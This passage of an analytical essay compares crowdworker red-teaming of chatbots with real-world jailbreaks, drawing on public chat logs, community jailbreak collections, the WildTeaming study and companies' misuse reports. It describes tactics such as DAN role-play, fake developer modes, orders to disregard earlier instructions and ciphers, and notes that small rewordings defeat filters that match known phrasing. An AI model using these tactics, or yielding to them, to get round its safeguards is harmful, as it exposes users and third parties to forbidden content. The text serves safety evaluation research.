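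Someone who attacks for fun has more freedom than a crowdworker on a timed task to try strange ideas that will probably fail. An attack in a log may also be the work of several people who built on each other's attempts, whereas workers on paid projects usually start alone.

Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as non-malicious, but their method made any other finding unlikely. They recruited the people who were most active in open discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. They also made the absence of malice part of their definition, and they acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews are good evidence of why people jailbreak chatbots openly, but they don't show how many others do it quietly for worse reasons.

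### People who want forbidden content

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains just over a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers offered free access to the models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Users didn't need an account but had to agree that the team could publish their conversations. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, a rough count of users.

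To find toxic content, the team ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, and an open-source program called Detoxify. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. Most of the messages that only one tool flagged proved toxic on inspection, so either tool alone would have missed many. OpenAI's tool classified nearly nine in ten of the toxic user messages as sexual.

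Many of these users didn't invent their attacks. Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of jailbreaks that were circulating online, and the seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. Only 211 users sent one that sets up an interactive erotic story, but they sent it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, the best-known jailbreak of the time, told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. In total, 531 users sent it 2,337 times, or about four times each. The erotica prompt produced a flagged reply 62% of the time, compared with only 16% for DAN. People who want a particular kind of content apparently find a prompt that works and keep using it.

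The most common copied jailbreak is therefore the erotica prompt if one counts messages, but DAN if one counts users. A paid collection that matched the proportions by message would not match the proportions by user. Messages are the better unit for estimating how often a system will produce forbidden content, and users are better for estimating how many people attack it.

Because real attackers copy jailbreaks, their messages are repetitive, like those of some crowdworkers. In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, a list of typical jailbreak phrases matched 6,403 messages, but these contained only 2,199 different texts. Crowdworkers reuse a template to save time, whereas real users reuse a jailbreak because it worked before or because somebody recommended it. Repetition alone doesn't make a paid collection unrealistic, but the attacks that crowdworkers repeat may well differ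 from the ones real users repeat.

WildChat's success rates count an attack as successful only if one of the tools flagged the reply, so a jailbreak that produced calm, polite instructions for a fraud would probably have counted as a failure. The users were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues believe that most had some connection to technology, that links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid under their own names. Free access to models that otherwise cost money presumably attracted heavy users of all kinds.

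### Finding attacks in the logs

The attacks in a large chat log aren't labeled, so researchers have to find them, and their method affects what real attackers seem to be doing. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), is the log from which Zeng and colleagues took their English conversations. It contains a million conversations from 210,479 internet addresses, recorded from April to August 2023. The site let people chat with 25 models for free without registering, and it published rankings of the models to keep users interested. Some visitors came specifically to compare the models, which encourages people to probe them.

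Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service over every message. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total, and sexual content was again the largest category. In an analysis of jailbreaks, they counted a conversation as an "attempt" if the service flagged anything the user wrote, and as a "success" if it flagged anything the model wrote.

These definitions are convenient but depend little on the user's tactics. If a user openly asks an unprotected model for an explicit story and gets one, the exchange counts as a successful jailbreak even though it involved no trick. An exchange in which someone gets dangerous instructions by asking in harmless-looking language may not count at all. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the service probably missed many harmful messages, and they found some of these when they read conversations themselves.

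Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide a way to estimate how many. They built *ToxicChat* from the opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, the default model on the same site, over two weeks in spring 2023. An automatic tool set aside many messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.10% were toxic. The researchers gave an additional label to messages that used seemingly harmless text to try to trick the chatbot into toxic replies. These jailbreaks made up 1.75% of the total, or about 180 messages.

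Lin and colleagues then tested existing tools on half of the data. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic online comments are, caught 2.7% and 1.2% at its recommended setting. Developers had mostly built such tools for social media, where abuse tends to be open. Newer tools may do much better, but the labels that come with LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, and studies that rely on them miss whatever those labels miss. ToxicChat contains only opening messages, so it leaves out any attack that develops over a conversation.

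Searching for typical phrases finds different messages than searching for toxic content. Zeng and colleagues searched for insults, threats, commands to ignore earlier instructions and similar phrases. OpenAI's labels for harassment and hate covered only 10% of the 31,755 messages this search found. The search picked up jailbreaks with no toxic content, while OpenAI's service picked up toxic requests that were not aimed at the chatbot.

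The search still seems to have missed many attacks. Its jailbreak phrases appeared in 0.43% of users' messages. Even if all of these were opening messages, only about 0.8% of conversations would contain jailbreaks, less than half the rate in ToxicChat. The two samples cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, but human readers can also recognise jailbreaks that don't use any of the listed phrases. A reader also checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four that belonged in one of the categories. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but because about 95% of all messages were unflagged, even a low miss rate would mean many missed attacks.

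Gaps like these can make paid attacks look more or less representative than they are. Suppose that people make 1,000 real attacks, half of them crude and half disguised, and that a filter catches 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the disguised ones. If the record includes only the attacks the filter catches, it will contain 400 crude attacks and 50 disguised ones. A paid collection with only crude tactics and one with only disguised tactics would each cover half of the real attacks, but judged against the record, the first would appear to cover 89% and the second 11%.

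Visitors to a free demonstration site would be unrepresentative of chatbot users even with better filters. Within the site, the attack rate also varied between models. Zheng and colleagues counted attempts in 23% of conversations with one version of Vicuna but only 3% with another, a difference that may partly come from people who sent the same prompt many times. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models using OpenAI's harassment and hate labels. The share of messages flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for opening messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for messages sent after the model had replied. An opening message can't be a reaction to the model's behaviour, so most of the variation reflects who chose which model and what they expected from it. Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their overall rates to deployed chatbots in general, and a bank's customer service bot would presumably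 attract different users.

### Hobbyist jailbreakers

The people who write the jailbreaks that others copy are easier to find where they share them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them were identified as jailbreaks, mostly from tags that users had given them.

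These jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. Anthropic's paid crowdworkers also included a few persistent contributors and many occasional ones, but they had no way to take up a stranger's idea and improve it over several months.

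Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families. Most families had fewer than nine versions, and these came from an average of two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that a jailbreak spreads when people find that it works and otherwise soon disappears.

The original DAN family relied on role-play alone. A later family combined several tactics, including an order to disregard earlier instructions, a made-up developer mode and a demand that the model invent an answer if it didn't know one. Its prompts were more than twice as long on average. Across the whole collection, jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that jailbreak writers were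 adapting to the defences.

Adapting a jailbreak can take very little work. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Most of the jailbreaks rarely worked on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. But when they changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A defence that recognises known wording gives little protection against people who keep editing, and a set of attacks collected once from paid crowdworkers contains no record of that editing.

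New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections therefore probably lack some of the jailbreaks that work best at any given time, since the people who write them have the most to lose by publishing them.

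A narrower sample shows how much the choice of source can matter. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) took 78 prompts from one website devoted to jailbreaks, covering February to April 2023. They sorted them into ten patterns and three broad types, which can occur together:

- Pretending places the request in a different setting, such as a role-play or a scientific experiment. It appeared in 97% of the prompts.
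- Privilege escalation claims that the model is in a special mode without restrictions. It appeared in 18%.
- Attention shifting turns the request into another task, such as a translation or the continuation of a text. It appeared in 6%.

The 97% figure for pretending can't be applied to all real attacks at the time, because it comes from a site that collected templates into which anyone could paste a request. The site's users could also vote on how well each template worked. Role-play suits a reusable template, but slow persuasion over 20 messages doesn't, because each step depends on the chatbot's last reply. Attacks tailored to a single request don't suit one either. The site was also one of Shen and colleagues' sources, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

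Collections like these also don't measure how often people use each jailbreak. Shen and colleagues count a prompt that thousands of people use in much the same way as one that nobody tried after its author posted it. Researchers can use these collections to check whether a paid collection contains a known tactic, but they need logs to check whether the tactic is as common there as in real use.

Published jailbreaks do not always work. Some that Shen and colleagues tested made the models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered. Votes and comments presumably filter out many of the failures over time, so a community's most popular jailbreaks are probably harder to stop than the average attack by one of its members.

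### Criminals and state actors

Research logs and public forums are poor places to look for serious criminals. WildChat's users had to click through two notices that their conversations might be published, which gave anyone planning a crime a good reason to go elsewhere. Most public evidence about how these criminals use chatbots comes from AI companies' reports on the accounts they have caught.

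Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists the report's seven areas as cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits.

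These goals differ greatly from the insults and discriminatory jokes that dominated Anthropic's paid collection of 2021 and 2022, which had no requests for malicious software. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A collection from 2022 can therefore lack a goal that is central to serious attackers a few years later, although the two figures aren't fairly comparable, because Anthropic selected these accounts for hacking and models had become far more useful for it in the meantime.

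The way such attackers work is also hard to reproduce in a paid task. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they coordinate the work, rather than in technical skill. A crowdworker's attack is normally a single conversation with a single harmful result, but a hacking operation may consist of many separate requests, some harmless on their own. Someone who judged each conversation individually could miss the operation's purpose.

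Some criminals may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. A request to correct an email's grammar looks much the same whether the email is honest or part of a fraud, so a safety-trained chatbot has little reason to refuse it. A crowdworker who has to make the chatbot say something harmful would have no reason to write such a request.

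Criminals and state actors can also be persistent. The same OpenAI report describes a covert influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds cases of romance scams and further influence operations. The accompanying article, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different stages.

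Developers can use these reports to check whether a collection of paid attacks includes the right goals, because the attackers in them were real and often had the means to do serious harm. But the reports don't give reliable proportions, because they cover only cases that the companies detected and decided to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. An attacker who avoids all four doesn't appear in its reports, however often they use Claude. Careful attackers are less likely to be caught, so the published cases probably make real attackers look clumsier than they are. Attackers who divide the work between several companies' models are even harder to find, because each company may see only a series of ordinary requests.

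## Measuring the overlap between paid and real attacks

No single record covers every kind of real attacker, but a researcher can still measure the overlap between one paid collection and one deployment log. Someone first has to label each attack with its tactic and merge labels that mean the same thing, so that tactics can be counted across thousands of free-form messages. The researcher also has to adjust for the sizes of the two sets, because a larger set will contain more tactics simply by being larger. These steps can affect the measured overlap as much as the attackers' behaviour does.

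### Labelling tactics and merging duplicates

A fixed list of tactics helps keep labels consistent. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, adopted one for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The list divides single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each attack gets one label, for its dominant mechanism, so coverage is easy to calculate.

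Many real jailbreaks combine several tactics, so a researcher who records all of them has to decide when a combined attack counts as covered. Suppose an attack uses six tactics, and each independently has a 75% chance of appearing in the paid collection. If all six must appear, the attack has an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of counting as covered. If one is enough, the chance is over 99.9%. The same two sets of attacks could therefore seem to overlap very little or almost completely, depending on the rule.

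The level of detail has a similar effect. Almost any paid collection will contain examples of every family in a list of four broad ones, but few will contain most of the tactics in a list of several thousand. The list should also have a category for attacks that involve no trick. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families and adds a "No Technique" category for participants who succeeded by simply asking. A comparison without such a category could leave out much of what Anthropic's workers wrote, since most of their attacks were on models with weak defences.

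Duplicates can be labels or whole messages. If one labeller writes "role-play" and another writes "acting as a character", the count of tactics is too high until someone merges the two. Repeated messages require more judgement because counting by message and counting by user can give different results, as they did for the copied jailbreaks in WildChat. Either method can be right, but the paid and real attacks have to be counted the same way. Removing copied jailbreaks from a log while keeping hundreds of insults written from a template in a paid collection would make the real attacks look more varied than they are.

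### A worked example

Suppose that crowdworkers and real customers have both attacked the bookshop chatbot that must not give away the ending of a detective novel. A researcher sorts the attacks into five tactics, with these invented results:

| Tactic | Share of paid attacks | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 20% |
| False justification | 25% | 5% |
| Role-play | 10% | 15% |
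| Request in another language | 5% | 35% |
| Cipher | 0% | 25% |

The number of tactics a researcher finds depends on how many attacks they read. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, because a larger catch contains more rare ones. Their solution is rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller catch would have contained. If tactic *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a large collection, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen attacks uses it is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of different tactics among those *n* attacks is therefore

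*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all tactics. Ten paid attacks would contain 3.0 tactics on average and ten real attacks 4.0. With 100 attacks from each set, the averages would be 4.0 and 5.0. The real set has about one more tactic in both cases, but someone who compared ten paid attacks with 100 real ones would find a difference of two.

Once the sets are comparable, the researcher can calculate coverage. Four of the five real tactics appear in the paid collection. The missing tactic, the cipher, accounts for 25% of real attacks, so coverage is 75%. This figure assumes a large paid collection. With only ten paid attacks, average coverage would be 49%, mainly because a set that small often contains no request in another language.

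Coverage can also overstate the overlap, because one example of a tactic counts as much as a thousand. If a crowdworker added one cipher message to a collection of 1,000 attacks, coverage would rise from 75% to 100%, although the collection would barely change.

Total variation distance measures how much the proportions differ. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

½ × (40 + 20 + 5 + 30 + 25) = 60%.

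The researcher would have to change the tactic of 60% of the paid attacks to match the real proportions. The distance is also the largest difference between the two sets in the share of attacks that any group of tactics makes up. That group is plain requests and false justifications, which together make up 85% of paid attacks but only 25% of real ones. Adding the cipher message that completed the coverage would reduce the distance only to 59.9%.

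### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Researchers can also compare the two sets with a classifier, using the procedure described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). They mix equal numbers of items from both sets, hold some back, train the classifier on the rest to predict which set each item came from, and measure its accuracy on the held-out items. If the sets have the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

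In the bookshop example, someone who knew only each attack's tactic would do best to guess "paid" for every plain request and false justification and "real" for everything else. That rule is right for 85% of the paid attacks and 75% of the real ones, or 80% overall. For two equally large sets, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, a relationship that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) also uses. So if a classifier is reliably 80% accurate on new data, the distance is at least 60%.

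Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, developed estimates of this kind because knowing only that two sets differ is often uninformative. Two sets of real-world data are rarely identical, and with enough examples a test will detect even a trivial difference.

A classifier's main advantage is that it can work on the full text, so nobody has to label tactics first. But it can then use any difference between the sets, including ones unrelated to tactics. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using features of a small language model's internal state as it processed the prompt. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time. The datasets ranged from jailbreaks to office emails, so this was probably easier than telling two sets of attacks apart. Even so, crowdworkers and real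 users write on different websites, under different instructions and often in different years, and a classifier could reach high accuracy from length and formatting alone. Giving it only the tactic labels avoids this problem, but someone then has to label the attacks.

All these measures need a baseline, because a gap between paid and real attacks could be no larger than the gap between two sets of real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with real user queries and found that the attack sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022, depending on the measure) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

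Chance alone can also produce an apparent gap. Suppose attackers use 100 tactics equally often, and two researchers each collect 100 attacks from the same people. On average, the total variation distance between their samples will be about 52%, and one sample will cover 63% of the attacks in the other. The problem gets worse as labels become finer. A researcher can estimate how much of a difference comes from chance by splitting one collection at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

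### How WildTeaming counted tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) counted tactics in both logged and paid attacks. The researchers, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, mainly wanted to collect real jailbreak tactics and have language models combine them into new attacks for testing and training chatbots. They published the comparison to show that logs were a better source of tactics than existing datasets.

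They took their real attacks from single-exchange conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. As candidates, they selected those in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged either the user's message or the reply. They included flagged replies because the service sometimes misses disguised requests. Including them probably mattered, since Zhao and colleagues found that in the first two months of WildChat, the chatbots' messages were toxic more often than the users' messages.

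The researchers then sent each candidate to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the model's reply as harmful. This left 16,854 prompts.

They read about 200 of these themselves and identified 35 tactics. Some are familiar, such as playing an evil chatbot or using coded language. Others are closer to features of style, such as a polite tone or an irrelevant instruction about the length of a story. GPT-4 labelled the rest. For each prompt, it wrote a plain version of the underlying request, compared this with the original, and listed every tactic it found, quoting the relevant passage. If a tactic was not among the 35, GPT-4 named and defined it.

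The result was 105,438 mentions of tactics, many of which described the same idea in different words. To merge them, the researchers converted each tactic's definition into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped definitions with similar embeddings. They used definitions instead of names because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. Merging left 5,688 clusters.

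For comparison, they counted tactics in attacks from other sources. These included community jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected and prompts from two safety benchmarks, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. Three more sets came from PAIR, TAP and PAP, automatic methods in which a language model rewrites harmful requests. The last three were public safety-training datasets: Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, Safe-RLHF and the data Anthropic collected from crowdworkers.

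| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| Both logs together | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Community jailbreaks | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 3.24 | 280 |
| DecodingTrust | 5 | 1.60 | 5 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 |
| Anthropic's paid data | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |
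| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | 500 | 1.82 | 66 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 2.07 | 84 |

The logged attacks contained 3.5 times as many tactics per prompt as Anthropic's paid data and 86 times as many distinct clusters. The researchers concluded that public safety-training data lacked sufficiently adversarial examples.

### Does the WildTeaming comparison hold up?

Much of the 86-fold difference comes from sample size, since there were 34 times as many logged prompts as paid ones. As a sample grows, new attacks increasingly repeat tactics already in it, so a random subset keeps, on average, at least a proportional share of the clusters. Five hundred prompts are 3% of the logged set, so they would contain on average at least 3% of its clusters, or about 169, which is 2.6 times the 66 in the paid data. The true ratio could be much higher, but calculating it by rarefaction would require the number of prompts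 in each cluster, which the published totals don't include.

The community jailbreaks are a fairer comparison because there were only 666 of them. A random 500 would contain between 383 and 510 clusters, or 5.8 to 7.7 times as many as the paid data. This is partly because each community prompt contains more tactics. Comparing equal numbers of tactic mentions removes that effect. GPT-4 found 884 mentions in the paid prompts and 4,378 in the community ones, and a random 884 of the community mentions would cover at least 103 clusters, still 1.6 times as many as the paid data. For the logs, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 48 clusters, which is too low to show whether they were more varied than the paid data.

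The filter also biased the comparison in favour of the logs. The researchers discarded logged prompts as trivial unless they had produced a harmful reply from a lightly defended model. The paid prompts were a sample from a training dataset and included whatever the workers had written, so the comparison was between successful real attacks and unfiltered paid ones. Putting the paid prompts through Tulu2-7B and Llama Guard as well would have been fairer. It is hard to predict how much that would have changed the result, because a lightly defended model also answers some plain requests, and those would have passed the filter in either set.

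The labelling may also have widened the gap. GPT-4 was instructed to be exhaustive, and a long prompt has more passages to label than a short one. Community jailbreaks often run to hundreds of words, while a crowdworker who sees a reply after every message can start with one sentence and develop the attack from there. If a worker builds up a pretext over four messages, the tactic may not be visible in any single message, so counting tactics per prompt may miss it.

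The clusters are rough. One cluster for role-play as a rule-breaking character also contains threats to the model's existence, which most people would call a different tactic. Conversely, the seed list has separate entries for disguising a request as a conversation, a play script and two kinds of data file, which the MLCommons list of 17 mechanisms would probably combine. The 5,688 clusters therefore don't each represent a distinct idea. Applying the same method to every source reduces this problem, unless the method splits elaborate prompts more finely than simple ones.

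The sources also differ in age and target. Anthropic's workers wrote their attacks in 2021 and 2022, mostly against models that had not been trained on earlier attacks. The users in the two logs wrote in 2023 or later, often to safety-trained models and with published jailbreaks to copy. Some of the apparent difference between paid and unpaid attackers may therefore come from the later dates and stronger defences. Variety may also be an unreliable sign of realism. PAIR, an automatic method, produced 162 clusters from 400 prompts, well over twice the number in the larger paid sample.

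### Variety and overlap

Even a perfect count of the clusters in each dataset would not measure how much the datasets overlap. If GPT-4 found 66 tactics in the paid data and 510 in the community prompts, all 66 could be among the 510 or none could, and the published table would fit either case equally well.

The 66 paid clusters can match at most 66 of the 5,688 clusters in the logs, or 1.2%. The share of real attacks covered could be considerably higher, because common tactics count for more when coverage is measured by frequency. According to *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the 20 largest clusters account for only a small fraction of all tactic mentions, which suggests that the paid data could not reach high coverage by matching a few popular tactics. However, the rarer tactics often occur alongside common ones such as fictional justifications, so coverage might be much higher if an attack counts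 as covered when any of its tactics appears in the paid data.

The 500 prompts are also only a small sample of the 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's collection. A tactic that occurs in one paid attack in 1,000 would appear about 39 times in the full collection but have only a 39% chance of appearing in the sample. Coverage depends on whether a tactic occurs anywhere in the collection, so the sample makes Anthropic's workers look less inventive than they were. Estimating how many tactics a sample has missed requires separate statistical methods.

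The overlap between the two logs gives a rough baseline for judging paid collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M had 2,526 clusters and WildChat had 3,903, but together they had only 5,688. If the merging worked the same way in all three counts, the logs shared 2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688 = 741 clusters. WildChat therefore contained 29% of the clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though both logs recorded real users of free chatbots at around the same time. A paid collection that contained 29% of a log's clusters would cover that log about as well as another log does. Rare tactics and overly fine labels probably account for much of the low figure, and weighting clusters by frequency would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

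The comparison is good evidence that Anthropic's paid attacks were simpler and less varied than the jailbreaks people shared in 2023, but weak evidence about how many real tactics the paid collection lacks.

### What teachers tested and what users tried

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measured overlap directly, although its testers were college educators, not crowdworkers. The 87 educators took an online course about AI and, as an assignment, built chatbots for their own work, such as tutors and syllabus assistants. They wrote each bot's instructions, tested it by chatting with it and could then release it. The platform saved every conversation, so the researchers could compare the builders' tests with what users later did.

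The educators built 214 bots, of which 36 reached users. Between February 2025 and July 2026, these 36 had 902 conversations with students, instructors and college staff. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled every user message as desired use, adversarial use or neither, and labelled each adversarial message by intent. The intents included getting answers the bot should withhold, having it write an assignment, probing its limits, jailbreaking it and avoiding detection of AI-written work. The model's message labels agreed moderately well with a human's (kappa = 0.71).

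The comparison used pairs of one bot and one intent. If students asked a physics tutor for direct answers, that pair counted as tested if the tutor's builder had also asked it for direct answers. Builders had tested 91% of the pairs for desired use. Users attacked 14 bots, which produced 23 adversarial pairs, and builders had tested six of these (26%). Four of those six were attempts to probe the bot's limits.

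Users tried to get forbidden answers from eight bots, but the builders had tested only two of them for this. Giving away answers made up 38% of the bots' failures with users, compared with 4% of their failures in the builders' own tests. In 92% of the cases where a bot gave away answers to users, its instructions already prohibited this, so the builders had anticipated the problem.

With only 23 pairs, 26% is a rough estimate. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 48%. Several pairs can come from the same bot, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even 48% would be far below the 91% for desired use.

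Some of that gap would exist even if the builders had behaved exactly like users, because rare behaviour is less likely to appear in a short test. The median educator held only three test conversations. If a desired use occurs in 60% of a bot's conversations and an attack in 5%, three randomly chosen user conversations would include the desired use 94% of the time and the attack 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so their figures overstate how much of the gap came from the builders' habits. The findings about forbidden answers are harder to explain by chance alone, because builders who had written a rule against direct answers had an obvious reason to test it.

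Educators who tested their bots more did not have more reliable bots. Across the 36 released bots, the correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, whereas it would have been negative if testing had helped. Xiao and colleagues think the educators tested enough but tested the wrong things. The low coverage of attacks fits that explanation, but 36 bots are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from testing, since the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.4. Educators may also have spent more time testing the bots that gave them trouble, which would hide some of the benefit.

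These results don't transfer easily to crowdworkers. Nobody asked or paid the educators to attack their bots, and as Xiao and colleagues point out, people who test their own teaching bot tend to imagine a cooperative student. A crowdworker sets out to attack the bot and would probably have tried to get forbidden answers. The study also checked each bot against its own builder's tests, whereas a company pools the work of hundreds of attackers. If the 87 educators had pooled their tests, coverage would have been at least as high and probably higher.

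Finally, most of the intents are goals, not tactics, so the study shows that builders often failed to anticipate what users wanted but doesn't compare how the two groups tried to get it. Anthropic's paid collection had a similar gap because its workers never asked for malicious software. Closing this kind of gap may depend more on information about users than on inventive attackers.

### The missing comparison

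No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have labelled a crowdworker collection and a deployment log with the same list of tactics and reported their overlap. One reason may be that few crowdworker exercises are available for comparison. In its review of manual red teaming, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists only two crowdworker exercises, Anthropic's collection and a 2024 exercise by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. It omits STAR and OpenAI's bounty experiment, but the number is small even with these included.

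Organisational habits may be another reason. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, found that few used research on users to decide which harms to look for. Red teaming often took place just before release, when it was hard to connect to early design work or to what users did later. By contrast, one interviewee said his company recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. This brings real users' habits into a paid exercise, although people may attack differently once it becomes their job.

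Most of the materials for a direct comparison already exist. Anthropic's collection, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are all public, and the MLCommons list is short enough for people to apply by hand to single messages. A researcher could draw equal random samples from the three sources, put them through the same filter, hide their origin from the labellers, and report coverage and total variation distance. Comparing WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M would provide the baseline. However, the result would describe attacks from 2021 to 2024 on models that are now obsolete. Kaur argues that a large public corpus of real attacks should be a higher priority than bigger benchmarks. A current comparison would need such a corpus, or a developer willing to run the analysis on its private logs.

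## How far human invention goes

The attacks Anthropic bought in 2021 and 2022 were simpler and less varied than the jailbreaks people shared in 2023. Paid workers may run out of ideas, in which case paying them for more hours would add little, but a tactic can also be missing from a paid collection for more ordinary reasons.

Suppose that no attack on the bookshop's chatbot uses a cipher. One worker may have thought of it but had only six minutes per conversation. Another may have tried it and garbled the message. A third may have assumed that the chatbot couldn't read ciphers. Or the idea may never have occurred to anyone. Only the last of these is a limit on invention. A developer can pay for more time, hire more skilled people and tell them more about the target, but can't make anyone think of a new idea. Even this limit would matter less if real users shared it, because their attacks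 would lack the same tactics.

### A claimed ceiling on complexity

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argued that there is a limit to how complex real users' jailbreaks get. They gathered 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. Nearly two million came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The other collections included two from DEF CON attack contests and one from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

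The researchers used automatic toxicity scores to sort the conversations. If the user and the chatbot both wrote something toxic, they counted a successful jailbreak. If only the user did, they counted an unsuccessful one. Everything else was an ordinary conversation. They then took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection, 103,981 in all, and scored the text on 12 measures of complexity. The main ones were:

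| Measure | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|
| Length | The text is long |
| Type-token ratio | Few words repeat |
| Compression ratio | A compression program finds little repetition to remove |
| Negative log-likelihood | A small language model finds the wording hard to predict |
| Tokens per byte | The text breaks into many small fragments when a model reads it |
| Deviation from Zipf's law | Common and rare words occur in unusual proportions |
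| Readability score | A reader needs more years of schooling |
| Entity density | A reader has to keep many people, places and things in mind |
| Coherence | Messages share words, subjects and sentence structure with earlier ones |

To compare two types of conversation, they used Cliff's delta. If *X* is the score of a random conversation of one type and *Y* the score of a random conversation of the other,

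δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*).

A delta (δ) of 1 means that every *X* is higher than every *Y*, and 0 means that neither tends to be higher. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, that corresponds to *X* being higher in 50.8% of pairs. Positive and negative values can cancel out in an average, but only three of the 36 were outside the range that the researchers considered negligible (−0.15 to 0.15). All three involved successful jailbreaks, which tended to be longer than ordinary conversations (δ = 0.20) and more repetitive on two measures (δ = −0.18 and −0.16). Longer texts usually repeat more words, so all three results may reflect the same difference.

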